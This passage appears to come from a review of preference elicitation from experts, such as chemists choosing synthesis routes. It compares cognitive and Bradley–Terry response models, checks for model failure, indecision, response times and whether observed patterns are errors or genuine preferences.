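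More information about the weights isn't useful if the same route is best under every set of weights that is still plausible. The software can then recommend that route and stop. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) describes a method with this kind of goal. The method re-ranks the options after each answer, then asks about the first pair in the current ranking that the user hasn't yet compared. The only thing the user sets is the largest loss they would tolerate from a wrong choice.

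### A replay with recorded answers

De Peuter and colleagues tested the loop on the rental-property answers. For each of 75 participants, the program chose one recorded query at a time, received the person's answer, and updated its belief. After each of 25 answers, the researchers measured the average probability that the program assigned to the person's choices in the remaining queries. Each query showed three properties, so random guessing would give a probability of one third.

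CRCS and LC-CRCS predicted the remaining choices significantly better than Bradley–Terry, the salient-feature model and the linear context logit at every step after the start (p < 0.01). LC-CRCS also did better than CRCS, even when it had seen very few answers. The linear context logit came close to the cognitive models on the full dataset, but here it was much further behind. De Peuter and colleagues explain that several of the context effects in these data are built into CRCS, while the linear context logit has to learn them.

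The answers came from real people, so this is the best evidence that a cognitive likelihood reduces the number of questions needed. But the data suit the model because the original experiment deliberately covered the whole range of decoys. Software that shows a chemist ordinary routes, two at a time, would produce fewer context effects.

The measure of success may also favour confident models. Suppose one of two options has a 60% chance of being chosen. A model that assigns the true probabilities of 60% and 40% gives the actual choice an average probability of 0.52, while a model that assigns 100% to the more likely option scores 0.60. The NLL would penalise this overconfidence. De Peuter and colleagues also plotted a logarithmic version of their measure, but they report significance tests only for the non-logarithmic one.

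Finally, a replay can't show how people react to the program's choices, because the participants had answered these queries long before, in a different order. A live program that keeps selecting the most informative trade-offs may give a person one hard decision after another, and the person may tire or start using shortcuts.

### Computing time between questions

The table gives the average computing time for one participant, and the same time divided by 25.

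| Model | One participant | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 8 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Salient features | 10 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Linear context logit | 28 hours | 67 minutes |
| CRCS | 20 hours | 48 minutes |
| LC-CRCS | 40 hours | 96 minutes |

No chemist will wait 48 minutes for the next question, so this version of the loop is too slow for live use. A company could send her one question a day, but her priorities might change before the 25th question.

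The cognitive theory is probably not the main cause of the delay. The linear context logit, which contains no cognitive theory or neural network, took longer than CRCS, although it ran on one processor core and CRCS on two. The slow models all have more unknowns, which take more particles to cover. With five million particles and 1,000 candidate queries, the program would have to calculate five billion sets of answer probabilities before each question.

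Much of this work could happen before the expert arrives. The particles come from the priors, which are the same for every chemist. If the candidate queries are also fixed, the software can calculate all the answer probabilities once and store them. For a million particles and 1,000 pairs, that is a billion numbers, or about four gigabytes. After each answer, the software would only need to update the weights and recalculate the averages, which should take seconds. This would have been harder in the replay, because each participant had their own valuations of the properties and so saw different options.

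Inference could be faster if a simple distribution replaced the particles and was adjusted until it was as close as possible to the posterior. Wang and colleagues do this in under a second, using a Bradley–Terry likelihood. In principle, q̂ could replace Bradley–Terry because it is differentiable, but a simple distribution may describe the posterior badly if the answers fit two very different combinations of w and θ.

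A program can also learn in advance how to choose. In *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026) generated many synthetic users from established models of pointing and typing errors, and trained a neural network on them to choose which keyboard layout to try next. When adapting a virtual-reality keyboard for real people, the network needed significantly fewer trials than a standard optimiser. The system also estimates how much a new person differs from the synthetic users, and relies more on a standard method when the difference is large. The same approach might work for questions to chemists, with CRCS as the source of synthetic users. However, nobody can directly measure whether the software has inferred a chemist's preferences correctly, as Liao and colleagues could with typing performance.

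### Three simulated design tasks

De Peuter and colleagues also tested whether the inferred weights lead to good recommendations. They simulated designers who answered queries about three options and measured *regret*, here the difference in utility between the best design for each designer and the one the program recommended.

The first task was designing the front of a car, where five numbers set the thickness of metal parts and the designer trades off three objectives. The utility depends on the objective with the largest weighted distance from its ideal value. At each step, the program generated 1,000 random queries and asked the most informative one. In 300 simulated sessions, regret fell quickly and recommendations were good after about 10 queries. The error in the inferred weights also fell quickly, but the error in the choice parameters fell much less. This suggests that the program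 can recommend a good design without precise estimates of the choice parameters.

The second task involved a network of storm drains, with six objectives and a weighted-sum utility. Recommendations were good after fewer than 10 queries, again over 300 sessions. Both tasks were still slow to compute. A 50-query session for the car took 9 hours, and a 100-query session for the drains took 10 hours.

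The third task was planning synthesis routes with AiZynthFinder, an open-source program that searches for ways to make a molecule. It normally scores routes mainly by how many of the required molecules are in stock. De Peuter and colleagues replaced this score with a weighted sum of properties such as the cost of reactants, the stability of intermediates and the chance of success. They simulated 100 chemists with different weights, inferred each one's weights from 50 queries, and planned routes to 100 molecules for each chemist. The best route on the personalised list had a higher utility for the simulated chemist than the best on AiZynthFinder's own list, both when they considered only the top route and when they considered the top ten. The personalised version found slightly fewer solved routes on average (42.75 against 45.62).

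In all three studies, q̂ both generated the simulated people's answers and interpreted them. The studies therefore test whether the program can recover weights when its response model is exactly right, not whether real designers or chemists answer this way. They also can't reveal a mistake in the neural networks, because the same mistake would affect both the answers and their interpretation. None of the studies ran Bradley–Terry for comparison. AiZynthFinder had no information about the simulated chemists' preferences, so a planner that had learned them with almost any reasonable response model might have beaten it.

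### Asking real chemists

The 2023 Novartis study by Choung and colleagues is the largest of these tests with working chemists, although it used a plain logistic curve as its response model. The question was deliberately vague. The chemists had to imagine an early drug search and say which of two molecules they would follow up, without spending long on it.

The researchers began with two trial rounds, in which 9 and then 14 chemists judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeats. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. If chance agreement is one half, two chemists chose the same molecule about 70% and 66% of the time. Chemists' agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.60 and 0.59, or about 80%.

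These figures limit how much information one answer can provide. Someone who repeats 80% of their answers when asked again, and who finds every pair equally hard, gives their usual answer about 89% of the time. Even an ideal question would then provide only about half a bit. The worked example gave 0.75 bits, but it assumed that the chemist never misjudges an ordering.

The main study collected the answers in batches of 1,000. After each batch, the program made 100 predictions for each pair, each with random parts of the network switched off, and chose the pairs for which the predicted difference in score varied most. This resembles choosing by information gain, because both methods select pairs for which plausible versions of the model give different predictions. It is also quick enough for a large study, but selecting in batches means that the program can't use each answer to choose the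 next pair. Choung and colleagues didn't collect answers for a parallel set of random pairs, so the study doesn't show how many answers this selection saved.

A formula for information gain leaves out how hard a pair is for the expert to compare. After the first round, some chemists said that certain pairs were inherently hard because both molecules contained groups known to cause problems, so the researchers removed such pairs. They also combined the answers of all 35 chemists into one model, so it learned shared preferences rather than any individual's. They note that people often reduce a complicated choice to a few variables they can keep in mind and that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet taken this into account.

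### Newer work with experts

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five art experts rated paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared the same paintings in pairs. Comparisons reduced the effect of differences in how the experts used the scale, and helped most on subjective qualities such as artistic conception. But a ranking from comparisons has arbitrary units, so it can't show whether the best painting in one category is better than the best in another.

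Pairs also limit how much an expert can express. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts judged videos of behaviour either in pairs or in larger groups. Most found the group version more efficient, and nine felt it gave them more control, but it took more mental effort. One expert preferred pairs because there was less to look at. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a user study of a method that lets people set bounds on each objective. The method led to better results and more trust than pairwise comparisons, but participants rated its mental effort at 3.75 on average, against 2.75 for pairs. Since effort is one of the limits that θ describes, a designer who changes the format will probably need to estimate θ again.

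Software can also learn more from each answer without making the question harder. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the time people take to choose, and cites earlier research in which this made learning substantially more efficient. That research used a simple cognitive model in which a person gathers evidence until it clearly favours one option, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. This may be the easiest way to add cognitive theory to a live system, because it needs no extra questions or large simulations.

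Experts may also want to continue longer than the software needs. In *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (2023), Ou, Mayer and Butz had 60 people with different levels of expertise improve texts, photographs and 3D models by repeatedly ranking four versions. Novices reached the same quality as experts, but experts expressed clearer preferences, took more rounds and were less satisfied at the end. An expert's low satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the program has modelled the expert's preferences wrongly.

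No published study seems to have tested a computationally rational response model on practising experts. De Peuter and colleagues used datasets of people choosing hotels, homes, cars and voting districts, and simulated the designers and chemists. Some of the same researchers have since moved closer to real laboratories. In *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery* (2024), Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues break down chemists' preferences among molecules into parts that a person can read. In *Bridging Chemists and AI* (2026), Guo, Kabeshov and colleagues worked with the drug company AstraZeneca on a framework that uses experts to evaluate synthesis routes. Synthesis routes are the natural subject for the missing test. Half of a group of chemists would get questions chosen with CRCS and the other half questions chosen with Bradley–Terry,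 and the test would compare how well the software predicts each half's later choices.

### Comparisons that reveal beliefs

A company may also want to record what experts know, such as which yields a reaction is likely to give. It can use pairwise comparisons for this by asking a chemist which of two outcomes is more likely. Her answer is evidence about what she believes, not what she wants.

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, use such answers to infer an expert's belief as a probability distribution p over many variables at once. People are bad at estimating how strongly two variables are related, but their comparisons can reveal it indirectly. The response model is a random utility model in which the logarithm of p(x) takes the place of the utility. If the noise has the Gumbel form, this gives Bradley–Terry:

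p(x over x′) = p(x)^(1/s) / [p(x)^(1/s) + p(x′)^(1/s)],

where s is the size of the noise. With s = 1, an expert who thinks one outcome is twice as likely as another picks it two-thirds of the time. The 2024 method uses a different noise distribution, which raises this to 75%.

The noise matters more for learning an expert's beliefs than for learning preferences. Doubling every utility weight leaves the order of the routes unchanged, so an observer who gets only the scale wrong can still recommend the right one. But the scale of log p determines how sure the expert is. Suppose a chemist expects a yield of 60%, give or take 5 points, and answers with noise scale s = 4. An observer who assumes s = 1 would infer the same average but a spread of 10 points. No number of these comparisons can correct the error, so the observer has to learn the noise another way, such as from questions with a known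 answer.

Mikkola and colleagues represent the belief with a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one. They tested it on simulated experts and on a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, but not on human experts. The language model ranked sets of possible California housing districts by how likely they were. After 220 rankings, the inferred distribution closely resembled the real housing data in several respects. Most tests used rankings of five options, and results from pairs were less accurate. In one test with six variables and 100 queries, the error was 2.69 with pairs and 1.46 with rankings of five.

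*Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) improves on this with a method that needs only pairwise comparisons. It still takes hundreds to thousands of them, again from simulated experts, because it must learn the shape of a whole distribution rather than a few weights. Both methods were tested on candidates drawn at random. Choosing each pair for its information gain might considerably reduce the number needed, and the 2024 paper suggests this as future work.

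## Checking the model and recognising its failures

A response model can fail because the software computes it badly, because the expert doesn't choose the way it assumes, or because she has no settled weights to estimate. No single test detects all of these failures. The five checks below are ordered by how much of the expert's time they take, and the first takes none.

### Five checks

The first check is whether the software can recover known parameters. The designer picks values of w and θ, simulates answers to as many queries as the chemist will see, fits the model, and compares the estimates with the true values. If the check fails, the estimates may stay near the prior average whatever the true values were. Or the errors may be correlated, so that when a simulated chemist's weight on cost is overestimated, the noise is underestimated. The uncertainty should also be accurate, so that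 for 100 simulated chemists, about 90 of the 90% intervals contain the true weight. The simulated answers should come from a slow Monte Carlo version of the cognitive model, because simulating them from q̂ would hide the errors in q̂. The designer can then repeat the exercise with simulated chemists who choose in some other way, to see how inaccurate the estimated weights become when the theory is wrong.

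Next, the designer should test the model on answers left out of the fit, including some about routes that appear nowhere in the training data. The model's average NLL on these answers should be lower than Bradley–Terry's. Its probabilities should also be accurate, so that if it gives 100 answers a probability of 80% each, about 80 of them occur. A model can pass on average and still fail on one kind of query, for example by being too confident about large trade-offs, so the designer should sort the errors by type of query. The percentage of correct guesses is a cruder measure because it treats a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%.

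Asking the chemist about the same pair twice helps show how much of the remaining error is noise. If the model gives one answer a probability of p, she should answer the same way twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 58% when p = 0.7. If she repeats 80% of her answers, as the Novartis chemists did, much of the modelled noise is systematic, and the model probably lacks an attribute or a rule that she uses. If she repeats fewer answers than predicted, the model is overconfident or her preferences have changed. With 20 repeats, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so the designer may need to pool data from several chemists. Swapping the positions of the two routes the second time also exposes a habit of picking whichever is on the left.

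Pairs in which one route is better on every attribute separate the models sharply. If the software asks 20 such questions, and the better route is only slightly better in each, Thurstone's model predicts about 10 mistakes, while the computationally rational model with ε = 0.1 predicts about one. If the mistakes cluster on one attribute, the designer may be wrong about which direction the expert prefers. For example, a chemist might like a longer route because she trusts each of its steps. If she makes mistakes even when one route is much better, she may not be reading the options. These pairs provide almost no information about w, so a few are enough.

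The last check compares w with a separate measure of what the chemist wants. She could rank ten routes, say how much cheaper a less reliable route must be for her to like it equally, or let the software record which routes she later runs in the laboratory. A model fails this check if it predicts her answers well but orders the routes differently, as the models fitted without a penalty did for the voting districts. The separate measure also has errors, so a disagreement shows only that at least one of the two is wrong.

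### Why good predictions can hide wrong weights

Two chemists show why the last check is necessary. Both choose according to the computationally rational model with error-free orderings. One puts a weight of 0.6 on low cost and 0.4 on reliability, with a calculation noise of 2. The other puts 0.8 on low cost and 0.2 on reliability, with a calculation noise of 0.8. The table uses the same normal approximation as the earlier worked example.

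| Route 1 leads on cost by | Route 1 trails on reliability by | Chosen by the 0.6 chemist | Chosen by the 0.8 chemist | Better route for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 96% | 97% | Route 1 for both |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 95% | 96% | Route 2; Route 1 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 95% | 97% | Route 2; Route 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 93% | 94% | Route 2; tie |

The 0.6 chemist cares less about cost, but her estimates are so rough that she relies on knowing which route is cheaper. The 0.8 chemist cares more about cost and calculates better. Their answers are so similar that an observer would need more than a thousand answers to these four queries to favour the right description by 20 to 1. Yet in the second and third rows, the software should recommend opposite routes to the two chemists. The software could predict either chemist's answer with 95% confidence, but that would not show whether the answer is good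 for her.

Held-out answers to the same kinds of query can't fix this, so the designer has to measure the noise separately. One way is to ask questions that have a known right answer, where a noise of 2 causes far more mistakes than a noise of 0.8.

### When the expert follows rules that the model lacks

A weighted sum assumes that each extra unit of an attribute counts the same. A chemist may instead treat any yield above 60% as good enough. She would then strongly prefer a yield of 70% to one of 50%, but be almost indifferent between 65% and 85%. Asking about pairs that differ by the same amount at different levels reveals such rules.

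Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, learn the rules from the comparisons themselves. (The figures here come from the preprint; Cousins and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.) In their model, a person first edits each attribute, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold or letting its benefit level off, and then adds up the results:

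p(Route 1) = F( Σ [hₖ(x₁ₖ) − hₖ(x₂ₖ)] ), with the sum over all attributes k.

Here hₖ is the editing rule for attribute k, and F is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function. A rule can also depend on another attribute. Cousins and colleagues derive this form from simple assumptions about choice. One is that the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C. Another is that the separate effects of changing two attributes determine the effect of changing both.

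The tests of the model used recorded choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, from 15 participants in one study and 40 in another. The model was fitted to each person separately. The tests also included five simulated decision-makers, each making 1,000 comparisons using rules that people had described in interviews. The table gives the average share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

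| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Learned editing rules | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The learned rules predicted real people's choices hardly better than logistic regression did, but their advantage is that people can read them. In the rules learned for one participant, having any dependents mattered much more than how many, past crimes hardly mattered, and extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents. These rules predicted 78% of the participant's choices correctly, against 76% for logistic regression. For the simulated person whom Cousins and colleagues examined in detail, the learned rules matched the ones that person used. But nobody asked the real participants whether they recognised their own rules, and Cousins and colleagues say that the approach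 still needs user studies.

The model also leaves out the ordinal observations central to the computationally rational model. One simulated person gave a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life. If three patients would gain 5, 10 and 15 years, this rule puts 15 ahead of 10 by one point and 10 ahead of 5 by one point. An additive score would then put 15 ahead of 5 by two points, but the person's rule gives only one, so no editing rule can reproduce it exactly. A designer who suspects that experts use both thresholds and orderings could put the edited attributes into the cognitive model's latent utility and retrain its networks.

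### When the expert is torn

A chemist who gives cost and reliability equal weight may compare two routes, one better on cost by 0.05 and the other better on reliability by 0.05. In another pair, both differences may be 0.9. Bradley–Terry predicts an even split for each pair, but she may not care which route she picks from the first and may struggle to decide on the second.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) separate these cases by adding up the evidence for each option separately. Let s₁ be the weighted sum of Route 1's leads and s₂ the weighted sum of Route 2's. The person is indifferent if s₁ + s₂ is below a threshold, and torn if this total is large but |s₁ − s₂| is less than a fixed fraction of it. For the chemist, both sums are 0.025 in the first pair and 0.45 in the second.

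There is some evidence that people feel torn in this way. Flanigan and Si coded 20 interviews in which people talked through three choices about kidney patients. They looked for signs of indecision such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort with choosing. Eighteen people showed at least one sign, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices.

To measure the harm from forcing people to answer, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with different weights on five attributes. When indecisive, these people flipped a coin, followed the most important attribute that favoured one option, or chose the option most like themselves. The observer always assumed Bradley–Terry when estimating their weights. The error in the estimated weights was 14–24% of the largest possible error, but negligible for people who always answered as the observer assumed. In 38 of 40 runs, people who followed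 their most important attribute made it look even more important.

Yet the software's choices were usually good. On average they lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available utility, because the inferred weights still pointed in roughly the right direction. In the worst case, the loss was between 17% and 39% of the largest range of utility at stake in any choice. A company that tested such software on typical routes could easily miss these larger losses.

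One remedy is to add a button for "I can't decide". Suppose Route 1 leads on cost by as much as it trails on reliability, and the chemist is torn when |s₁ − s₂| is less than a quarter of the total. Without noise, a report that she is torn shows that her weight on cost lies between 0.375 and 0.625. A forced answer would show only which side of 0.5 it is on. In one set of simulations, using such reports brought the total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 queries. After 100 queries, the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced answers that followed Bradley–Terry perfectly. Discarding the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34, because the remaining answers were no longer a fair sample. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent added almost nothing.

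These gains depend on people pressing the button when the model predicts they should. Flanigan and Si warn that people might press it to avoid the effort of deciding. The designer can check for this by including some easy pairs, where a careful expert should rarely need the button. A model such as CRCS would also need retraining, with an extra output for the undecided answer.

Some preferences can't be expressed in a single comparison. A chemist may want a project's routes not to depend on the same supplier, so whether she prefers Route A depends on the routes already chosen. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of isolated pairs can't reveal the strongest preferences of this kind, even if the observer knows that they might exist. The software then has to ask about whole sets of routes, or ask her to state such requirements in words.

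### When there is no settled preference to find

A chemist who has never thought about the cost of disposing of solvents can't say how much it matters to her. If she's asked anyway, she'll still pick an answer, and the model will treat it as evidence about a weight she hasn't formed yet.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) models people who form preferences during a conversation. Each person starts with opinions about only a few attributes. A question is enough to bring out an opinion on some of the rest, while others require examples and the most technical require an explanation. In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten attributes, such as neckline and material. None could state a preference on all ten without help. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples they had asked for, and in 75%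 after an explanation. The study counted any stated preference as a success and didn't test whether it lasted.

The same researchers built CoShop, a benchmark in which a language model talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and then recommends five items. The shopper picks one, and the model succeeds only if that item is the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to help the shopper form them. None of the five models tested scored above 56% in any product category, and none volunteered explanations of technical attributes. Developers have since released stronger models. The simulated shoppers followed the researchers' own theory, so the scores measure how well a model helps shoppers who behave as that theory describes, rather than how well it helps real people.

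Chemists know their field much better than most shoppers know sweaters, but a chemist who is new to a particular reaction or company rule may still be forming a preference while answering. Repeating some pairs can reveal this, because random noise changes answers in both directions, whereas a preference that is still forming tends to shift them one way, for instance towards routes with less waste. The designer can respond by explaining unfamiliar attributes first, showing a few complete routes, and leaving the practice answers out of the fit. The example routes should be chosen carefully, because they may shape the preference being measured if, for instance, every low-waste route shown is also expensive.

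### When the options are long texts

The cognitive model takes a list of attribute values as input, but answers from a language model or written research plans don't come with such a list. De Peuter and colleagues leave this case unsolved.

A second program could read the texts and score their accuracy, length and clarity, but its mistakes would distort the estimated weights. Suppose an expert cares only about accuracy, and the program's accuracy scores contain as much random error as real variation. Suppose also that the program measures length perfectly, and that length has a correlation of 0.5 with true accuracy. A linear fit would then put about 40% of the weight on length. More answers wouldn't correct this, because length does help to predict the expert's choices.

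The reader may also make mistakes, such as skimming one text and missing an error, so the model needs to represent what she noticed. The CoShop results suggest how much this could matter. Saracay and colleagues let the simulated shoppers choose again using complete descriptions of the same items instead of the language models' reports. For one of the language models, the success rate rose significantly. The shoppers' preferences were the same, but the original reports had hidden or misrepresented information they needed.

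Until someone solves this, a designer can ask experts to mark the sentences that influenced them or to judge one quality at a time. The designer can also plant a known error in some texts and count how often the experts notice it. Route-planning software can avoid most of the problem by showing the same short list of attributes for every route.

### Adding response times and eye movements

A designer can also keep a simple choice model and collect more data with each answer. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, combine a Bradley–Terry likelihood for the answer with a likelihood for the time it took. In one version, the time follows an exponential distribution with an average of

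1 / exp(c₁|u(A) − u(B)| + c₂) seconds.

The constant c₂ sets the person's general speed, and c₁ sets how much faster they answer when the options differ more. With c₁ = 2 and c₂ = −3, the person takes 20 seconds on average to answer when the options are exactly tied and about 7 seconds when they differ by 0.5. The time spent looking at each attribute depends in the same way on the difference in value on that attribute alone.

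Thirty students compared mobile phone contracts on six attributes while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each answered 30 queries, taking 29 seconds per query on average. They spent the most time on the monthly fee, 4.4 seconds per query, and the least on the initial deposit, 1.4 seconds. Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding these data produces models closer to people's actual preferences. They tested this on held-out choices, so the experiment doesn't independently show that the weights were right. The researchers also left out every pair in which one contract was better on all attributes, which removed one of the most useful checks.

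The model's assumptions about attention can also conflict. Jiang and colleagues treat a long look at an attribute as a sign that it is important. But raising an attribute's weight increases the difference in value on that attribute, and their formula then predicts a shorter look if c₁ is positive. The same constants apply to response time, where c₁ has to be positive if people answer faster when the options differ more. A designer who uses eye tracking should probably estimate the two effects separately.

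Response time alone is easier to record, but a slow answer can mean that the options are close, the expert is torn, or the text is long. Including pairs known to be tied or very different can help calibrate response times for each expert.

### Changing the question or the expert

A designer can help people answer as the model assumes, rather than change the model to fit people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle collects points on a grid. Participants compared two short paths, and the researchers wanted them to judge either by partial return, the points collected along the path, or by regret, how far the path fell short of the best possible play.

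One experiment showed people the partial return or the regret of each path. Others trained people to calculate either quantity, or only changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" The new question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage answers based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage answers based on regret. The researchers then checked whether the answers moved towards the intended model and whether the learned reward function led to better play.

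| Change | Intended basis for answers | People in the changed group | Did the answers fit better? | Did learning improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then use a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
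| Train people, then use a new game | Regret | 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the quantity isn't possible in practice because the software would already need to know the reward function. Training is possible but tiring. Participants who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate in the new game than those who had learned partial return. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects are small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging moved people significantly towards regret instead.

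In the experiment where people learned to use partial return, their answers fitted the model better, but the reward function learned from those answers led to worse play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to answers based on partial return not always containing enough information to determine the reward function. A closer fit is therefore useful only if w can be inferred from answers that follow the model.

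The researchers say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. The experiments couldn't test this, because they gave participants the scoring rules and so fixed what everyone should want. Nobody has such rules for a chemist's preferences, and a lesson on how to weigh cost against reliability might teach her new priorities. It is safer to teach her the format, for example by asking her to assume that every listed price is current, and then check that her separate ranking of routes hasn't changed.

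### Error or preference?

Each of these remedies requires a decision about what belongs in w and what belongs in θ. If the designer attributes a pattern in the expert's answers to θ, the software treats it as a limit on her thinking rather than something she wants. It may then recommend a route that she has repeatedly rejected.

There is a good case for doing this with some patterns. If a chemist's choice between two routes changes when a poor third route appears, she probably doesn't want her projects to depend on what else was on the screen. Software that copied this habit would repeat her mistakes on thousands of routes, faster than she could supervise. Cousins and colleagues make a similar point about tiredness and the wording of questions. They suggest learning such effects so that the software can remove them, for instance by replacing a rule in the model with one the user chooses.

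The designer risks removing something the expert values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a utility function can misrepresent people whose values have no common scale. On this view, a chemist who hesitates between safety and cost may have no single underlying number to estimate, and a larger σcalc would then describe her hesitation without explaining it. They also argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values. The kidney participant for whom extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents may have been simplifying a hard problem, or may have believed that children should come first. The recorded choices are the same in either case, but only the belief is a reason for the software to follow the rule.

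Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role and negotiated by the people affected, rather than just one user's preferences. For a route planner, this might be a safety rule that applies whatever the chemist's weights are. The rule would settle some cases without a theory of her mistakes, but the software would still have to choose among the routes the rule allows.

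As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, answers alone can't settle the matter, but other evidence can help in a particular case.

The most direct test is to relax the suspected limit. The two chemists from the earlier table both usually choose Route 1 when it leads by 1.0 on cost and trails by 2.0 on reliability. If a tool reduces each chemist's calculation noise to 0.2, the same model predicts that the 0.6 chemist will choose Route 1 only 30% of the time, while the 0.8 chemist will still choose it 96% of the time. A preference for Route 1 that mostly disappears with the tool was mostly due to the limit, but the designer has much less reason to call the preference an error if it survives.

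The designer can also use questions with a known right answer to measure the limit and work out how large a pattern it should cause. Suppose a chemist's mistakes on such questions can explain a 5-point shift towards the cheaper route, but her answers show a 30-point shift. The other 25 points need a different explanation, perhaps a value that the model lacks.

Finally, the software can describe the pattern to the expert, for example "You nearly always choose the cheaper route, even when it fails twice as often", and ask her to accept, reject or explain it. Her reply isn't conclusive, because people may defend a habit after the fact or defer to the software. It is stronger evidence if she gives the same reply a week later, and if she applies it to new routes without a reminder.

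These tests can give conflicting results. For example, a chemist might stop using a rule when she has a calculator but still defend it when asked. The software can then keep both interpretations and recommend a route that does well under both. If no route does, the software should show her the best route under each and let her decide.
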